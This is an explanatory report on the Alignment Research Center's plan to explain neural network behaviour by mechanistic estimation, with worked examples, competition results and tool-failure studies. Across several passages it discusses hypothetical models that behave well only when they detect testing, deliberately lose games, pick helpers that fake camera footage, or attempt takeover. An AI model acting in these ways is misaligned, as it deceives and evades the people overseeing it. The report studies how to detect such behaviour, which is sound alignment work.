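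ARC has since withdrawn that allowance. It now wants to derive everything in a purely computational system, and will accept empirical regularities only in data from an unknown source. If losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC thinks an analyst should be able to derive that figure more accurately than they could estimate it by having the two play a set of games. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) states the general conjecture behind this, for cases where the analyst has the history of how training selected the parameters. The evidence so far comes mostly from simpler systems. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the results for networks with random weights to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to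 be much harder.

Applied to the examples so far, the rule gives the following division.

| Statement | Where the explanation gets it |
|---|---|
| "Obama" usually follows "Barack" | Learns it from text |
| One arithmetic problem in five is a division | Learns it from the problems |
| The calculator gets half its divisions right | Learns it from tests, or derives it from the calculator's design |
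| The agent writes the right expression 95% of the time | Derives it from the weights and the kinds of problem |
| A chess model rarely wins after losing its queen | Derives it from the rules and both players' programs |
| A model behaves nicely when asked | Derives it from the weights and facts about the prompts |

Matolcsi's examples of outside help differ in whether an explanation should derive the facts or learn them from data. A Python interpreter is a program, and ARC counts it as a well-defined computational environment, so the explanation should derive what the agent's code does. The contents of the internet and people's habits have to be learned from data. An analyst with the calculator's circuit diagram could derive its fault, but one with only the device would have to test it.

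ARC prefers simple facts about the data, and thinks this preference makes a sharp line unnecessary. For example, it is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", and a tiny set of the model's parameters represents it. It would be a very complicated fact, roughly as complicated as the model, that a particular model always behaves nicely when asked. ARC grants that this could be true of the data, since someone might have drawn prompts at random and thrown away each one on which the model misbehaved. But a learner that favours simple hypotheses would never settle on such a complicated one. ARC wants a giant collection of simple facts, corresponding very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters, from which an analyst can derive how well the model performs.

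Each of the two facts fits in one short English sentence, but the second is short only because "this model" stands in for perhaps a trillion parameters. ARC's comparison therefore depends on describing the environment in a language that has no name for the model, so that any hypothesis about the model has to spell out its weights. Someone has to impose this restriction, though it seems fair for a description of the outside world.

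The choice affects predictions. Suppose every training prompt carries some sign of being a test, and the model behaves well only when it sees such a sign. An analyst who records only the good behaviour will expect it to continue in every case after release. A second analyst learns from the training data only that every prompt carries the sign, and works out from the weights what the model does with and without it. Both accounts predict the behaviour in training perfectly. If 30% of prompts carry the sign after release, the second analyst will predict good behaviour in 30% of cases.

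Some data have no simpler description. If a model is trained on input-output pairs from a randomly drawn function, nothing shorter than the table of pairs will account for the data. ARC doesn't think this threatens the plan, because a model can be misaligned only if it does interesting internal work, with machinery for planning, memory and inference, and an explanation should derive the behaviour that such machinery produces. A memorized disaster, like the command triggered by one long number, needs no planning. But if that number never appeared in training, the model's response to it is a fact about the weights and not about the data, so the rule still requires a derivation.

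### What happened to the budget

The earlier plan had to divide a limited amount of computation among everything that could be explained. ARC hoped to design a loss function for explanations that reflected how important each thing was, so that the search would find the easiest and most important pieces first.

Matolcsi wrote that this required a language in which "Obama follows Barack" works like an axiom, so that the search gains nothing by looking for a cause. The same language had to make it easy to split "the AI behaves nicely in testing" into claims such as "the AI wants power" and "pretending to be nice in testing helps it get power". He knew of no good plan for building such a language.

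One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a problem like this. Nobody tells gradient descent which facts to memorize, such as the name Obama, and which to explain by a common pattern, such as falling apples and falling pears, yet it finds models that make this choice well. A loss function for explanations could perhaps treat a fact as basic only where the model does. A model that deceives on purpose has reasons for it, so its deception would not count as basic. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent only has to make the model perform well, whereas an explanation must also cover scheming that does not affect performance, without wasting effort on the many other things that don't affect it. He did not see what would distinguish the scheming from those other things.

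ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophe. A weaker model that people trust would have plenty of time to think and judge whether a stronger model's actions were catastrophic. The researchers would treat the two models as a single network and ask why it so rarely outputs "catastrophic". The answer might help them find the parts of the stronger model that mattered, but ARC had no plan for how to do this during Matolcsi's time there.

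By 2026 ARC believed that it no longer needed anything like this. It now writes its estimates as

Gₘ(X | π),

where X is the quantity in question, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation available. If X is random, π can be empty. If X has structure, π describes the structure. ARC hopes that a single π, about as large as the network, will help with typical questions about it. A very specific question, one that takes n bits to pick out, may need about n more bits of advice.

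Neyman and colleagues give an example of how π and m divide the work. A circuit takes 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49%, which has no reason behind it. The estimator finds that figure by computing the 1,024 cases, so nobody has to decide beforehand which accidental details to include in the explanation. If it has only enough computation for 512 cases, it counts those and assumes an even split for the rest.

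They also say the questions should be random, because if there were only one question, the "explanation" could just be its answer. And they want the search for π to take no more than a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total time would double, which they consider a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

ARC avoids the allocation problem partly by requiring more of π, which must now capture all the structure that the model has learned. ARC accepts that this makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. A smaller allocation problem remains for the environment, because ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model.

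Matolcsi's example of gravity seems less troubling here. A learner that has to predict what happens can store the fall of apples and the orbit of the Moon as separate facts, as the model does. Looking for the law behind them is worthwhile only if the law would improve the learner's predictions enough to justify the effort, and the same was true for the model. Still, one may learn the law while the other stores separate facts, and a weak learner could miss facts that a stronger model found.

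### Learning the inputs instead of the average

Winer sketches how combining learned facts with a derivation could outperform plain sampling. The task is to estimate the average of a function f(x) when x follows a normal distribution with known variance but unknown mean. The analyst estimates the mean from samples of x, then calculates the average of f over a normal distribution with that mean.

For example, suppose the variance is 1, the analyst has 100 samples, and f(x) = x² stands in for a model. If the true mean is μ, the right answer is μ² + 1, which is 2 when μ = 1.

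Plain averaging takes the mean of the squared samples. The variance of x² is 4μ² + 2, or 6 here, so the expected squared error is 6/100 = 0.06.

The other method first finds m, the mean of the 100 samples. Because m varies from sample to sample with variance 1/100, its square is too high by 0.01 on average. The corrected estimate is m² + 1 − 0.01, and its expected squared error is

4μ²/100 + 2/100² = 0.0402.

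Plain averaging would need about 150 samples to do as well. The other method's advantage varies widely with the true mean. At μ = 0, its error is 0.0002, 100 times smaller than plain averaging's 0.02. At μ = 3, its error is 0.36, compared with 0.38 for plain averaging.

As Winer says, nothing deep is going on, but the two methods use the data differently. The first treats the outputs of f as representative. The second uses the data to learn one fact about the inputs, their mean, and gets the rest by algebra, so its answer can be updated when the mean changes. If the mean moves from 1 to 2, the analyst only has to put in the new mean to get 5, while the average of the old outputs stays near 2.

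The second method also depends on assuming the right kind of distribution. If the variance is really 2, the correct answer at μ = 1 is 3, but the analyst who assumes a variance of 1 will get about 2, however many samples they have. With 100 samples, the expected squared error is about 1.06, compared with 0.16 for plain averaging. Similarly, a perfect derivation of a success rate gives the wrong result if it starts from a false hypothesis about the inputs. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that a description of the real world has to consist of learned hypotheses and that these need to generalize well.

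For realistic inputs, the hypothesis would have to be much richer than a normal distribution. It could be a generative model, which is a network that turns random noise into realistic data. In an example from Neyman and colleagues, one network makes pictures of animals from noise and a second classifies them, so an analyst can treat the pair as one function of the noise. If a neural network is used to detect catastrophes, even the question of how often a model causes one becomes purely mathematical.

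An ARC researcher who discussed this idea with a reader of Matolcsi's post doubted that it helped much. The researcher argued that someone has to train the generator on real data and then explain its behaviour too, so the method only moves the problem to the generator. The reader replied that if explaining a network takes few resources compared with training it, developers can explain the generator as well. The researcher agreed that the extra resources were not a separate objection, but said the generator would still contain regularities that come from the world.

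The calculator agent shows what the generator leaves unsolved. If a generator of arithmetic problems produces one division in ten when the real share is one in five, the agent will succeed on

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.9025

of the generated problems. An explanation could derive that 90.25% flawlessly and still be wrong about the real rate of 85.5%. For rare dangers the mismatch could be much worse, because a generator that never produces the signal for a coup would make a model that waits for one look harmless.

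The objection succeeds against the hope that a generator will remove the need for empirical facts. It is weaker against ARC's present scheme, which openly uses learned facts and doesn't require the explanation to cover why the world is as it is. A generator may be a good place to store such facts, provided that someone keeps checking it against new data.

### Environments that someone has optimized

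Winer forbids sampling for the model but allows it for everything else. He points out that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so these requests have to be counted. He justifies the difference by arguing that gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the parameters of nature in this way. In a footnote, he makes one exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data.

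The reasoning works well for the calculator. Its design may be faulty, but it cannot detect a test and perform better during one. An analyst who samples its divisions fairly will therefore learn its fault rate, as accurately as the number of samples allows. Sampling also works for the share of homework questions, at least until people's habits change.

Web pages are a harder case because people often write them with readers, search engines or AI agents in mind. A site might give correct prices to every visitor except an automated buyer with a large order. If an analyst looks up 1,000 random prices and finds no errors, they can rule out an error rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for lookups like those in the sample. The site's owner decides which visitors see the false price, so the error rate for large automated orders could still be 100%. ARC distrusts a model's clean test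 record for the same reason.

People can also behave differently when they think someone is checking, and a trading partner may be honest in many small deals to prepare for one large fraud. Other AIs are the clearest exception to Winer's argument, since training has optimized them in the same way as the model under study. If the analyst has their weights, the analyst can treat them as part of the computation instead of the environment. Christiano makes this point in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, where he says that predicting the winner of a chess game between two AIs requires understanding both. Including other AIs leaves more to explain, however, and an outside company may not share its model's weights. In the same discussion, a reader asked whether the plan extends to many AI agents interacting over long periods, as in the attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging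 Face, but got no answer.

The model can also change the environment from which the analyst learns. For example, an agent might post answers on a forum and later find them through a search engine. If the analyst learned that the forum is reliable, that would be partly a fact about the agent, and the analyst would have unknowingly generalized from samples of the agent's behaviour. Copies of the model in the environment raise the same difficulty. Describing their behaviour could take about as much information as the model itself, so the preference for simple facts would no longer keep "this model behaves nicely" out of the description of the world.

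The knowledge standard limits how much this matters for deception. If a dishonest page fools both the analyst and the model, the result may be bad, but the model has made an honest mistake. The danger is when the model can recognize the trap but the learned facts are not enough to distinguish it from an ordinary page. If spotting such traps ever lowered the model's loss, a learner that had everything needed to predict the loss would spot them too. That condition is hard to meet, and an adversary would try to keep the learner from meeting it.

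Winer's argument therefore supports sampling the parts of the world that nobody has optimized to pass the analyst's checks. Those parts make up much of the world and include most of what an arithmetic agent needs, but less of what an agent needs to negotiate, browse or manage other AIs.

### Explaining by goals

People usually explain the behaviour of other agents by their goals. Matolcsi, for example, expects to find food on a shop's shelves in the morning because the shop has fairly competent employees whose job is to put it there. He doesn't know where they buy the food or how it travels. This is a teleological explanation, and he thought there was no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents.

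The same pattern of explanation would defeat the purpose if it covered too much. For example, a complete teleological account of the diamond in the vault is that the cameras show a diamond because a very competent AI has the goal of making them show one. This is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that feeds the cameras a false picture. Matolcsi never learned how much ARC would allow such explanations to cover.

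In 2022, ARC had already ruled out such explanations for the model under study. A reader of its proposal described an explanation that was vague about how the predictor worked and "just says that it does work". Christiano replied that the kind of argument he wanted had to show which activations are correlated, in what ways, and why that leads to the predictions.

The 2026 scheme suggests treating the shop staff as part of the environment too. An analyst can learn that the shelves were full on 98 mornings out of 100 and use this as a fact, without mentioning anyone's goals. But goals help predict what happens in new situations. If the usual supplier goes out of business, an analyst can't tell from the record of past mornings what will happen next, but one who knows what the staff are trying to do can expect them to find another supplier. A good learner would therefore probably come to represent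 something like goals. It would then have the same weakness as in the vault example, because knowing that an agent will reach its goal isn't enough to predict how.

How food gets onto shelves hardly matters, but when the vault AI builds another AI or hires people to help it, how those helpers achieve their goals matters a great deal. Matolcsi warned that if an explanation assumes the helpers competently pursue their assigned goals, it can't be used to determine whether they do so by legitimate means. Detailed knowledge of the first AI would be of little use if the helpers did all the tampering.

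ARC agreed with the warning. It replied that if an AI builds another AI to do the job, both people and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned and how it will generalize. An aligned AI is not guaranteed to align its successors or to handle any other challenge. ARC hopes to give automated researchers good alignment techniques, as it does for human ones, but it does not promise that all future systems will be aligned.

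This is a reasonable reply when the first AI is as uncertain as its overseers. If it hires a guard with good references who turns out to be a thief, it has made a real error of judgement, but its overseers could not have expected its explanation to reveal the theft, because the AI didn't know about it.

The reply is weaker when the vault AI knows more about its helper than people do. Imagine two helpers with identical records on camera. With each, the camera shows the diamond on 99 nights out of 100, but one helper locks the doors and the other loops old video. If the vault AI has read both designs and picks the second because it loops the video, its uncertainty doesn't excuse leaving out the difference, and the knowledge standard requires the explanation to include it.

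Facts learned only from camera footage would not include the helper's ability to loop video. They might if the learning covered everything in training that could have taught the first AI to understand such designs, such as technical manuals it once had to predict. The choice of helper is also part of the first AI's own behaviour, so a mechanistic explanation has to derive that choice from the AI's weights and the design it read. If the derivation shows the AI selecting the helper for its ability to loop video, the tampering is visible before the helper starts work. If the explanation replaces this step with the statement that the AI chose a competent guard, it is teleological at the point where the AI decided to deceive.

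## Deriving the model's success from those facts

An explanation of the calculator agent's success has to derive the agent's 95% chance of writing the right expression from how the network works. This is the only number behind the agent's 85.5% success rate that has to come from the weights. It would be easy to estimate by testing the agent on 10,000 problems, usually to within half a percentage point. But the test would not show why the agent writes correct expressions, so it would give no warning of when the agent might stop.

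Neyman and colleagues show how strict this is with a network that turns n-bit inputs into numbers. A rough argument suggests that its outputs average zero, but the analyst runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimator then returns 1 as the average, while a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ because, as in Winer's example of the prime factors, it uses the known outputs only for the inputs that produced them and still estimates zero for the rest. For 30-bit inputs, its estimate is about 0.00000009.

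This is a terrible forecast, and anyone who had to bet would bet on 1. But sampling gives the right answer even when nobody knows the reason for it. The mechanistic estimator can return 1 only after someone supplies an argument for why the network always outputs 1, so accurate estimates are evidence that the explanation behind them contains the real reason. Loss-recovery scores are a less demanding test because they start from the model's measured performance.

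### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges such estimates against random sampling. It conjectures that mechanistic estimation can do at least as well for the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let M be an architecture, θ the network's parameters, and M_θ(c, x) the number that the network outputs for an input in two parts, c and x. If the output is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its average is a success rate. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π no larger than a constant multiple of θ. For every error tolerance ε, the estimator then has to meet three conditions:

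- It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which means at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- It is mechanistic.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random choices of c and x, and Var_x is the variance of the output as x changes. The right-hand side of the second condition is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator is allowed roughly the time that 10,000 runs take. For a yes-or-no outcome with a success rate of 85.5%, the variance is 0.855 × 0.145, or about 0.124, so the average of 10,000 runs would typically differ from the true rate by about 0.35 percentage points.

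π cannot simply contain the answer, because the context c is random and the estimator has to give the average over x for whichever c comes up. Suppose c is the first number in an arithmetic problem and x is the rest. The estimator must then work out how often the agent succeeds on problems that begin with that number. If the first number is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, so even a π with a trillion parameters could not list the answers.

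Meeting the conditions would not be enough for safety, because the error is an average over contexts. If ε = 0.01 and the average variance is 0.1, the permitted squared error is 0.00001, so an estimator could be completely wrong about one context in 100,000 and still pass if it were exact on the others. Sampling has the same weakness. Neyman and colleagues ask only that an estimator match sampling, because some networks contain accidental detail that no explanation can shorten. They expect an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

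They illustrate the possible gain with a catastrophe detector that goes off only when three independent conditions hold. Each holds for one output in a million, so the chance of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. An analyst who ran the model and waited for a catastrophe would need around 10¹⁸ samples. One who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million samples, or 3 million in total, and multiply the results. With these sample sizes, each analyst would expect to see each event only about once. A precise estimate would take perhaps a hundred times more samples with either method, so the ratio between the two sample counts would stay the same.

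The reduction in samples depends on the conditions being independent. If a single hidden plan made all three true together, each would be as common as before, but the chance of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. The analyst therefore has to use the way the network produces its outputs to show that the conditions are independent. The example is only partly mechanistic, because the analyst still estimates each condition's probability by sampling.

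An explanation might contain a false claim of independence, and the principle does not require the estimator to check. Neyman and colleagues defend this for a version in which one algorithm trains the network while another observes the training and writes π. In that version, the accuracy requirement applies on average over the randomness of training, so an explainer that regularly wrote falsehoods would fail it. They also argue that some true advice is impossible to verify with little computation. If training tried many sets of weights and kept one with an extremely high average output, the explainer could record this, but there might be no short proof of it from the finished weights.

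### One explanation for many questions

ARC's 2026 notation, Gₘ(X | π), allows the same π to be used for many quantities X and any computing budget m. Nobody has to guess beforehand which behaviour will matter, as they would if they chose one, such as the calculator agent's high score, and searched for its explanation. An explanation of the score alone could ignore how the agent words its answers, but one that has to help with typical questions about the agent can't, because someone might ask how often it apologizes.

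More computation should add detail to an explanation without requiring a new one, as it does for the circuit whose estimator counts as many of the 1,024 cases as its computation limit allows. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano distinguishes the structure a model has learned, all of which ARC wants to capture, from the exponential amount of unstructured detail in its behaviour. ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than those from the best empirical method.

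### Random networks

The clearest results so far concern networks with random weights. ARC had earlier tried to estimate the chance of rare outputs from more realistic models, and *Low probability estimation* reports that white-box methods beat naive sampling on that task. ARC has since moved to theoretical work on simpler models. By late 2025 it had mechanistic algorithms that competed with sampling on random versions of several mathematical problems, including the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

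*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between taking weighted sums and applying a simple function to each result. In the main experiments, that function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the task is to find one particular network's average output from its weights.

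In the first layer, the average activations are easy to calculate without running the network. A weighted sum of normal variables is normal, and if it has mean zero and standard deviation s, its average after ReLU is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Later layers are harder because the outputs of a ReLU are no longer normal. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, therefore carries a summary of each layer's activations forward to the next. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the activations are from a normal distribution. Keeping more orders improves the estimate in wide networks but takes more compute.

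For networks of fixed depth and width n, the researchers proved that one version of the algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof applies to networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the code still spends most of its running time on steps that involve few operations.

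The results for rare events are closest to what ARC wants for safety. In one test, the event was the network computing a number greater than 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation would produce no such event about 99% of the time.

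ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026 to improve on these methods. According to AIcrowd, competitors get the weights of random networks and must estimate each neuron's average activation within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that a leading mechanistic entry had 7.94 times the squared error of a method that ran the network on carefully spaced inputs. The organizers then changed the networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

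| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Layers ÷ width | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Network runs that the budget would buy | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |

ARC conjectures that the error of cumulant propagation is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest cumulant order. With K = 3, the change of shape would lower that limit by a factor of 8³, or 512. Sampling gains nothing comparable, because the budget still allows the same number of runs.

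The order did reverse. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* gives the standings on 10 September, about five weeks before submissions closed. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, counted as at least 10%, and lower is better. Pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. 504aldo, in tenth place out of 139, used a form of cumulant propagation and scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 220 times better. The leader's score works out to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ from its error and budget share, though 504aldo did not know how the leader's method worked.

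504aldo's entry is only partly deductive. It includes a table of 16 constants, one for each layer, that 504aldo fitted to eight public networks and then applied to new ones. This assumes that the new networks resemble the original eight, an assumption that ARC's rule forbids. It is reasonable when all the networks come from the same random process, but a trained network could differ from earlier ones in the respect that matters.

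These results provide little evidence about whether anyone can find explanations, because a network with independent random weights has learned nothing and so π can be empty. They show that an estimator can track averages and correlations through such a network, but this is only part of the plan.

### Networks that have learned something

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that learned simple tasks. Some are recurrent, meaning they apply the same weights at each step. Neyman and colleagues expect even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing weights makes interesting structure more likely to arise.

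*AlgZoo* equates explaining a model trained to reduce a particular loss with mechanistically estimating that loss. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) argues for the practical target of estimating the loss without samples, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. He warns that this can be surprisingly difficult even for models this small. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest model that the team more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. Christiano set a harsher standard in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, writing that ARC can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

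A commenter there replied that he had already done it, and posted a summary, written by the AI model Fable, of what his software had found. One network has to pick the second-largest of two numbers. If the two numbers are the coordinates of a point, the network is wrong only when the point lies in one of two narrow slices where the numbers are almost equal. Together the slices cover 1/12,915 of the full circle. Independent normal inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is also 1 in 12,915. This deduces the error rate without sampling, which would need over a million runs to estimate it to within about 10%.

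The evidence for a network with 432 parameters is weaker. The summary gives an accuracy of 0.953019 both from the weights and from random sampling. Independent calculations would rarely agree so closely, because even a million random inputs would leave a typical error of 0.0002 in the sampled figure. The exact match suggests that both figures count the same inputs. If so, the software has sorted the network's observed mistakes by cause. Sorting them is useful, but it doesn't predict how many mistakes the network will make.

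ARC has also made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. The first layer has to be very wide, and π consists of tables of coefficients that describe the function the network computes. As of late 2025, the team believed that an explainer could learn these tables during training, but it had not finished working out an efficient way to calculate the average output from them.

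Another approach is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, which, unlike an estimate, can't exceed the true accuracy. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that output the largest of k numbers. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which a computer can check. With 20 such numbers, there are about 10³⁶, which is too many. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once by using how the network works, so understanding the network can lead to a shorter proof or a better bound.

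The Alignment Research Center supported this work and considers it a useful springboard, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* rejects provable guarantees for large networks as an unworkable long-term goal. One difficulty is that a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a calculation adds up a million small errors, each no larger than 0.001. Unless a proof can rule out that they all have the same sign, it must allow for a total error of 1,000. An estimator that treats them as independent and equally likely to be positive or negative would give a typical total error of about 1. This estimate is far more useful, but only if the errors really are independent.

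In each of these results, the inputs come from a known distribution or a proof covers all of them, and a formula determines whether the answer is right. None involves an outside environment. The calculator agent's success would also depend on learned facts. Winer writes that the Alignment Research Center has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, although he now sees the topic as a series of bounded technical questions.

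### A chess player that isn't trying

Chess would be an intermediate case, because the rules supply a complete environment. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what a mechanistic explanation that people couldn't read would look like for a chess program. Christiano again answered that it would be a way to calculate win rates with less computation than playing the games. He expects the explanation to be as hard to find as one for a language model.

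The reader then asked how anyone would notice that the program had decided not to play well. Christiano replied that the estimator's output would never mention whether the program was trying. But its estimate of the chance of winning would be lower in games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation has to capture how trying makes winning more likely.

Suppose a program normally wins 80% of games from a certain position but only 10% when its opponent has a particular name, because something in its training taught it to lose to that player. A good estimator would return 80% for most names and 10% for that one. Some mechanism makes the program lose by changing its moves, and the explanation must include that mechanism to get the 10% right, though it doesn't have to identify it as an intention.

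The analyst can't tell the cause from the low number alone, since the program might also win only 10% of games against a much stronger player while doing its best. But the analyst can ask for another estimate with the same opponent and position but a different name. If the estimate rises to 80%, the opponent's strength was not the reason.

The derivation would include the calculator agent's beliefs in the same way. The agent's trust in the calculator leads it to pass on results without checking them, including faulty ones. If the agent came to doubt the calculator but kept passing on its results, the agent's forecast of its own success would fall, but the derived estimate would stay the same. If the doubt led it to check its answers, the estimate would rise. An explanation can therefore use a belief as a cause of an outcome without adopting it as a prediction of that outcome.

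Christiano hopes to handle attempts to take over in a similar way. The analyst would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, and that probability should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model can ensure that an investigation would find nothing. The analyst could instead ask what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks answering such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but he calls the approach far from bulletproof.

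Another commenter objected that a network's weights determine what it computes but not whether the result serves the people who use it, which depends on what they meant, what they had permitted and how others are affected. The commenter is right that someone has to supply the question an estimator answers. Christiano told a different commenter that ARC is starting with computations, where the question has an exact meaning, and will then move to things people can observe. He has some ideas for hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, but says they are far from complete.

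### The odds

Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians, working by hand, have discovered thousands of surprising facts and have reliably been able to explain them. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviours, so perhaps it can also find their explanations.

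He gives ARC's most ambitious goals a lower chance, about 10%, because they also involve handling real-world data and meeting a deadline. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

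Matolcsi mainly doubted whether the search had the resources to reach anything dangerous and how anyone could direct it towards hidden scheming. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the researcher who had returned to ARC claimed to have much clearer answers to most such questions. The researcher conceded that Matolcsi might not find the answers more comforting, but called them bolder and more falsifiable, and said this should help ARC either succeed or fail faster.

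Asking for all the learned structure eases the problem of direction but makes it matter even more how long the search takes. The history of mathematics offers limited reassurance, because people sometimes took centuries to explain a pattern they had noticed in an afternoon, while ARC's explainer is allowed only a constant multiple of the training time. However, the explainer has an advantage over those mathematicians because it can track the pattern as it forms.

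One commenter on *Returning to ARC* dismissed the plan as a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Someone replied that the plan might well fail but did not depend on P = NP. The version in which the explainer observes training supports the second point, because it does not require recovering an explanation from an arbitrary finished network.

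Christiano is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. He thinks that if the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. He says good examples in simple models would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

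## Testing whether the explanation follows the world or the model's beliefs

An analyst can change one thing at a time to find out whether they have explained the calculator agent's success or only its confidence. This report proposes the two tests below.

The world test changes the world but not the model's beliefs. The analyst replaces the calculator with one that gets every division wrong, without telling the model, and adds this fact to the explanation. The forecast of success should then fall if the explanation follows what actually happens, but not if it follows what the model believes.

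The belief test changes the model's beliefs but not the world. The analyst persuades the agent that the calculator gets every division wrong, although it still gets half of them right. The forecast from an explanation of belief should then fall, while the forecast from an explanation of success should change only if the agent starts to behave differently.

| Situation | Forecast from an explanation of belief | Forecast from an explanation of success |
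|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 95% | 85.5% |
| The calculator gets every division wrong, and the agent doesn't know | 95% | 76% |
| The agent wrongly believes that every division fails, but still passes on the results | 76% | 85.5% |

Suppose the agent's doubts lead it to do the divisions itself, and it gets 80% of them right once it has written the right expression. Its real success rate rises to 0.76 + 0.19 × 0.8, or 91.2%. An explanation of success that still predicted 85.5% would fail the belief test, so the analyst has to measure what the agent does after its belief changes.

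The size of a change matters as well as its direction. The earlier false account of the agent also gives 85.5% at the start, because its two errors cancel. Once the analyst adds that every division fails, the account's forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4%, but the agent actually scores 76%. The world test therefore reveals a mistake that matching the average could not.

The analyst has to supply the fact that someone has swapped the calculator. This should be easy under the plan in ARC's 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The plan keeps facts about the environment separate from the derivation, so the analyst would replace one fact and rerun the derivation.

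### Breaking the tools

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems along with a calculator's output, and corrupted the output by changing a digit, the size of the number or its sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best without a calculator.

Sun and colleagues also ran something close to the belief test by keeping the calculator broken but adding a warning that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. The facts about the calculator were the same with and without the warning, so an explanation of GPT-3.5's success would have to account for both of its figures by deriving how the warning changes what the model does with a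 result.

The world test gives a clear result only if the agent doesn't notice the fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six newer models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and trading, and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. Sometimes the tool returned an explicit error, and sometimes it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a silently wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call succeeded.

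A silent fault can therefore change the agent's beliefs as well as the world. An analyst could keep only the runs in which the agent seemed not to notice the fault. But Kraishan judged whether agents noticed from what they wrote, and an agent can notice a problem without mentioning it. The remaining runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as having harder tasks.

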